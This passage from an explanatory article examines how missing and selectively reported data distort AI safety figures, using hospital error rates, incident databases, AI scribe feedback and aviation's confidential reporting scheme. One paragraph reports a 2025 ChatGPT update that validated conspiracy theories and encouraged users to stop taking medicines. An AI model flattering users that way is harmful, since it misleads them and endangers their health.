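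Reweighting fails when those who share data differ from those who don't in a way that affects the result and that the analyst has not measured. Suppose the eight poorly staffed hospitals that shared were unusually careful and had an error rate of 4%, while the 72 that did not share had a rate of 5%. Reweighting would give 3.6%, when the true average is 4.3%. That is still closer than the plain average of 2.7%, but an analyst who knew only about staffing could not detect the remaining error. Reweighting also left the prediction for Opower's later sites about 30% too high.

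If no poorly staffed hospital shared its data, there would be nothing to reweight. If only a few did, the estimate would depend heavily on each one. Each of the eight stands for ten hospitals, so if one of them had an error rate of 13% instead of 5%, the estimate would rise by 0.8 percentage points.

### How bad could the silent hospitals be?

An analyst who doesn't trust the weights can calculate a range instead. Suppose 24 of 100 equal-sized hospitals report an average error rate of 3%, and nothing is known about the other 76. The error rate at those 76 could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the average for all 100 must lie between 0.7% (24 × 3% ÷ 100) and 76.7%.

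This range is useless in practice, but it is the only one that requires no assumptions. Its width always equals the share of hospitals that provided no data, here 76 percentage points. Narrowing it requires assuming a limit on how much those hospitals differ from the ones that did provide data.

| Assumed error rate at the silent hospitals | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 0.7% | 76.7% |
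| No higher than 20% | 0.7% | 15.9% |
| Half to twice the reported rate | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| One to three times the reported rate | 3.0% | 7.6% |

The last two ranges both contain the 4.4% from the earlier example, where the silent hospitals' rate was about 1.6 times the reported one. But the bottom row assumes silent hospitals are never better than the others. If hospitals shared data mainly to get help with a troublesome tool, the true average would lie below the whole range.

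A similar calculation can show whether an AI system harms one group more than others, even when most victims never report it. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who dealt with the system. If a group makes up 20% of a bank's loan applicants and 35% of its complaints, it has 1.75 times as many complaints as its size would suggest. If its members file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average applicant, their true risk is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 ÷ 1.25).

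When the researchers tested the method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, it identified groups already known to have suffered more harm, using only a fraction of the data. But the limit of 1.25 is an assumption, and real gaps in reporting can be much larger. In the vaccine reports, the gap between military and civilian men was nearly fourfold. With a gap that large, a group could be overrepresented in the complaints without facing any extra risk.

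The method also requires knowing who used the system. A bank has a list of its applicants, but nobody outside a chatbot company has a list of its users. Dai and colleagues exclude collections of news stories such as the AI Incident Database for a related reason: their entries do not record individuals' experiences with a particular system.

### Comparing two incomplete lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate the number of AI incidents. Suppose one database has 400 incidents and another has 250, with 50 in common. The first database contains 50 of the second one's 250 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, there are 2,000 in total (400 ÷ 0.2), and the two databases together hold 600 of them.

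This method assumes that being in one database makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be in the other. Databases that draw on the same news violate that assumption. Imagine 10,000 incidents, of which journalists cover 2,000. If the first database picks up 20% of the covered incidents at random and the second picks up 12.5%, they will have 400 and 250 entries, with about 50 in common. The estimate will again be about 2,000, the number of incidents in the news. The other 8,000 had no chance of entering either database, so the overlap provides no information about them.

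*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI risks, notes that incident databases miss unreported cases and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Two such databases will tend to miss the same incidents. A small group of contributors can make this worse. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. If some of these people also send cases to a second database, the overlap will be larger and the estimated total smaller.

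Other errors push the estimate up. If an analyst recognised only 25 of the 50 shared incidents because the two databases described the rest differently, the estimate would double to 4,000. This is a real risk with AI incidents, because databases record different details about each case. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two public databases that do so, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. In May 2024 they held 657 and 905 incidents respectively, but AIAAIC also accepts "controversies".

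An estimate for one year may also not hold for the next. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database is missing a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine and individual failures attract less coverage.

### Collecting data without the usual gatekeeper

The alternative is to change how cases reach the data. Each of these methods fixes part of the process by which harms become published records, but misses other cases.

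| Method | Step it repairs | Who or what may still be missing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of cases left out | Recording, for cases a study would otherwise lose | Cases nobody assessed | Staff time |
| Random audits | Noticing | Sites that can refuse | Expert reviewers |
| Automatic capture | Recording | Failures the software cannot detect | Storage and privacy protection |
| Direct reports from users | Passing on | Users who notice nothing or stay quiet | Sorting and checking reports |
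| Confidential reporting | Passing on | People with little to gain from protection | Independent staff |
| Legal protection for reporters | Passing on and publishing | Workplaces where nobody speaks up | Lawsuits, risk of leaked secrets |

Logs are the most modest of these methods. *CONSORT 2025 flow diagram* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides a template for reports of randomised trials that tracks participants from eligibility assessment to analysis, with the number at the start and reasons for any losses along the way. A regulator could keep the same kind of record for AI, listing all 100 hospitals it asked for an error rate, with their size, staffing and version of the tool. The log would show what share of hospitals did not report a rate and supply the information needed for reweighting, though it would not recover any missing rates.

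### Checking a random few

Random audits can recover the missing results. In the earlier example of verification bias, a tool caught 300 of 500 ill patients, but the hospital found so few of the other 200 that the tool appeared to catch 94%. If doctors examined 900 of the 9,000 unflagged patients, chosen at random, they would expect to find about 20 who were ill. Multiplying by ten gives 200 missed patients, and so the correct detection rate of 60%. By chance, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 50% and 70%, but even that range would rule out 94%.

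Examining 900 apparently healthy patients is expensive. Auditing hospitals could be much cheaper, because a regulator could inspect a random 12 of the 76 that didn't report results. It would probably find an average error rate close to 4.8%. Combining that with the 3.0% from the 24 hospitals that volunteered results gives an estimate of 4.4% for all 100.

Choosing 12 hospitals at random works only if those hospitals take part. Researchers evaluating American job training also began by choosing centres at random, but they abandoned random selection when most of the centres declined. A regulator therefore needs a legal right to the data, or enough money to persuade hospitals to provide it.

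Choosing people at random doesn't guarantee good answers, either. NASA once ran a survey that asked pilots about safety incidents instead of waiting for them to file reports. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) describes a review that concluded nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends. Many pilots appeared to have rounded their answers to convenient numbers.

### What software can record by itself

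Automatic recording avoids problems with memory. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, says that when an aircraft drops suddenly in turbulence, even senior pilots' estimates of the drop often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurement.

A hospital that stored its AI assistant's drafts could compare them with the final notes and find many mistakes that doctors had corrected without reporting them. But if a doctor overlooked a wrong dose, it would appear in both versions and the comparison wouldn't reveal it, so the data would lack the errors most likely to reach patients.

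Reported misuse can also rise because detection has improved. Trout and colleagues warn that the misuse figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic depend partly on how much each company invests in finding misuse, and that the criteria for detecting and reporting it may change.

### Asking the people who use it

Users can report problems directly, without relying on a manager or a journalist. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often doctors do this with AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and draft the notes. Doctors at a large American hospital system could type a comment about any draft inside the scribe's app, so reporting a problem took very little effort.

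The 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. All the comments came from 55 doctors, and one doctor wrote 151 of them, almost a third. The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety and sorted the other 390 by subject. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned drug names, doses and instructions. The next largest, with 67, concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often. Ranking medical specialities by complaints would therefore have made the scribe look worse in sleep medicine because one doctor was diligent about commenting.

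The other 415 doctors wrote nothing, but Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct errors without reporting them. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes a safety researcher, Ratwani, whose organisation found multiple errors per appointment when it evaluated AI scribes directly. If the scribe in this study made errors as often, doctors commented on fewer than one in a hundred of the appointments with errors. However, Ratwani's count includes omissions and unnecessary additions, many of which doctors may reasonably have thought too minor to mention.

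A few comments can still be very useful if someone investigates them. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a scribe whose developers linked each of about 107 comments, collected over three months, to an internal investigation. One comment led them to change the scribe's instructions to distinguish past from current medication orders. Another concerned a mix-up between two patients' data, a fault worth knowing about even if it happened only once. The developers had not found its cause.

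Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, want the public to be able to report problems with a particular AI system to an organisation that looks for patterns and acts on them. They knew of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI. The closest substitute is often social media. In April 2025, users complained online that an update to ChatGPT had made it validate conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medicines, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. That fault affected many people and produced funny or alarming screenshots, and complaints about a duller fault that misled only a few users would probably have spread much less.

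Whoever runs the reporting scheme becomes a new intermediary. A developer can fix a fault quickly but may ignore or conceal the reports, while an outside group can publish them but may not be able to make the developer act. In 2020 and 2021, the internet foundation Mozilla collected reports through a browser extension and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Outside projects also tend to depend on grants, and some have closed.

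### Why pilots confess

Aviation has the best-known scheme for getting people to report their own mistakes. In October 1974, an incident at United Airlines foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later, but only United's own staff heard about the incident. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, partly in response. NASA's newsletter for the scheme, *CALLBACK*, lists four principles: voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The FAA pays for the scheme, but NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences.

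Reporting also brings a pilot some protection. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine or suspend someone for a violation if they

- broke the rule by accident, without a crime, a crash or evidence of incompetence
- have had no violation on record in the previous five years
- sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

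Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify them and destroys the original.

The scheme received more than two million reports between 1976 and the end of 2023, including 106,087 in 2023. These led to 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use.

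NASA's *Supporting Statement* puts the running cost at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 for each of the 126,000 reports expected annually. Each report also takes the reporter about half an hour. NASA expects it would lose a significant amount of data if the legal protections ended, though nobody has tested this by removing them.

Even this scheme doesn't bypass employers entirely, because about 107,000 of the 126,000 reports come from airlines that forward reports their staff have already made. The immunity also affects who reports, because people who may have broken a rule gain more from reporting than people who only saw something worrying. The FAA says some reporters may be trying to reduce their own blame, although it thinks this is becoming less common. It also says NASA doesn't check most accounts, and advises against using the reports to measure trends. Reports fell by 39% in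 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop is weak evidence about whether flying had become safer.

AI companies would be harder than pilots to persuade to report honestly. A pilot fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away. A developer is more likely to fear a lawsuit from someone its product has harmed, so an equivalent promise would have to stop lawyers from using the report in court. That might persuade the developer to write an honest account, but could make compensation harder for the injured person to get. A compromise would be to protect the company's analysis while leaving the logs and other underlying facts available to courts.

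Finding the right staff would also be harder. NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that general-purpose AI can cause many kinds of harm in many settings, and no small team could be expert in all of them.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) reviews 11 American reporting systems. For AI, it recommends requiring companies to report a narrow set of severe events and letting anyone report less severe ones voluntarily. It warns that voluntary schemes may miss many events even when reporters have legal protection.

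Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators a "safe harbour", so that they can test a model in good faith without risking legal action. These protections could reveal things that a company has deliberately kept quiet, which few of the other methods can do. But whistleblowers must still be willing to risk their careers, and nobody seems to have measured how many AI failures such protections have brought to light.

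### Does it help to train the gatekeepers?

Another approach is to leave the gatekeepers in place and help them let more cases through. Researchers have tried this with the clinicians who recruit patients for trials. *Optimising recruitment and informed consent in randomised controlled trials* (Donovan, Rooshenas and colleagues, 2016) describes the programme with the most promising results, the British QuinteT Recruitment Intervention. Its researchers record staff explaining a trial to patients, interview the staff, and trace how patients reach them. They then give feedback and advice on the specific problems they find.

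Rooshenas, Scott and colleagues (2019), in *The QuinteT Recruitment Intervention supported five randomized trials to recruit to target*, used the trials' recruitment logs to compare results before and after the first advice.

| Trial | Approached patients who joined, before | After | Patients approached per site each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss surgery | 12.5% | 39.1% | No clear change |
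| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 40.0% | 52.6% | No clear change |
| Breast cancer drugs | 42.9% | 51.2% | Up 17% |
| Shoulder surgery | 34.8% | 58.6% | Down 57% |
| Hand surgery | 47.4% | 44.9% | Up 66% |

Overall, the share who joined rose from 39% to 50%. The increases for weight-loss surgery, breast cancer drugs and shoulder surgery were statistically significant. But there was no comparison group, and staff might have improved with practice anyway. The "before" figure for weight-loss surgery also comes from only 40 patients.

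The last column is more relevant to gatekeeping because it shows how many people got an invitation, but its results are mixed. The large fall in the shoulder trial may partly reflect the eight extra sites it opened. The study also doesn't show whether the additional patients were the older, sicker or less talkative ones whom clinicians tend not to invite.

Randomised studies are less encouraging. *Trainee Principal Investigator Could Improve Recruitment in Trauma Trials* summarises a 45-trial review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Only five of the studies were aimed at recruiters, and neither educational packages nor site visits had a significant effect. *Staff training to improve participant recruitment into surgical randomised controlled trials* found that a course made staff more confident, but it cites a systematic review that found little evidence that such training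 increases recruitment. By July 2024, researchers had published only seven randomised studies of ways to help trial staff recruit. One of these, which tested a digital course for trainee investigators, showed a statistically significant effect.

Hospitals that want staff to report AI errors should therefore be wary of relying on a training day. It would probably make nurses feel better prepared, but the hospital would have to count reports to know whether they reported more errors. Farrar and colleagues concluded from their review that research needs better support to become a normal part of clinical work. For reporting AI errors, that support could be a short form in the patient's record and time during the shift to fill it in.

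### Four questions to ask about an AI safety figure

1. Who could have withheld data? This includes users who had to notice a problem, as well as the companies and hospitals that had to release the record.
2. Could the result have affected that choice? A hospital that promised to share its error rate before it knew the figure is more believable than one that looked first.
3. What is the denominator? A count of incidents means little without the number of uses of the same version over the same period.
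4. How large is the silent share, and how bad would it have to be to change the decision? Suppose 24 of 100 hospitals report an average error rate of 3%, and a buyer would reject the tool if the true average were above 6%. The other 76 would have to average about 7%. The buyer can't know their rate, but can ask whether 7% is plausible.
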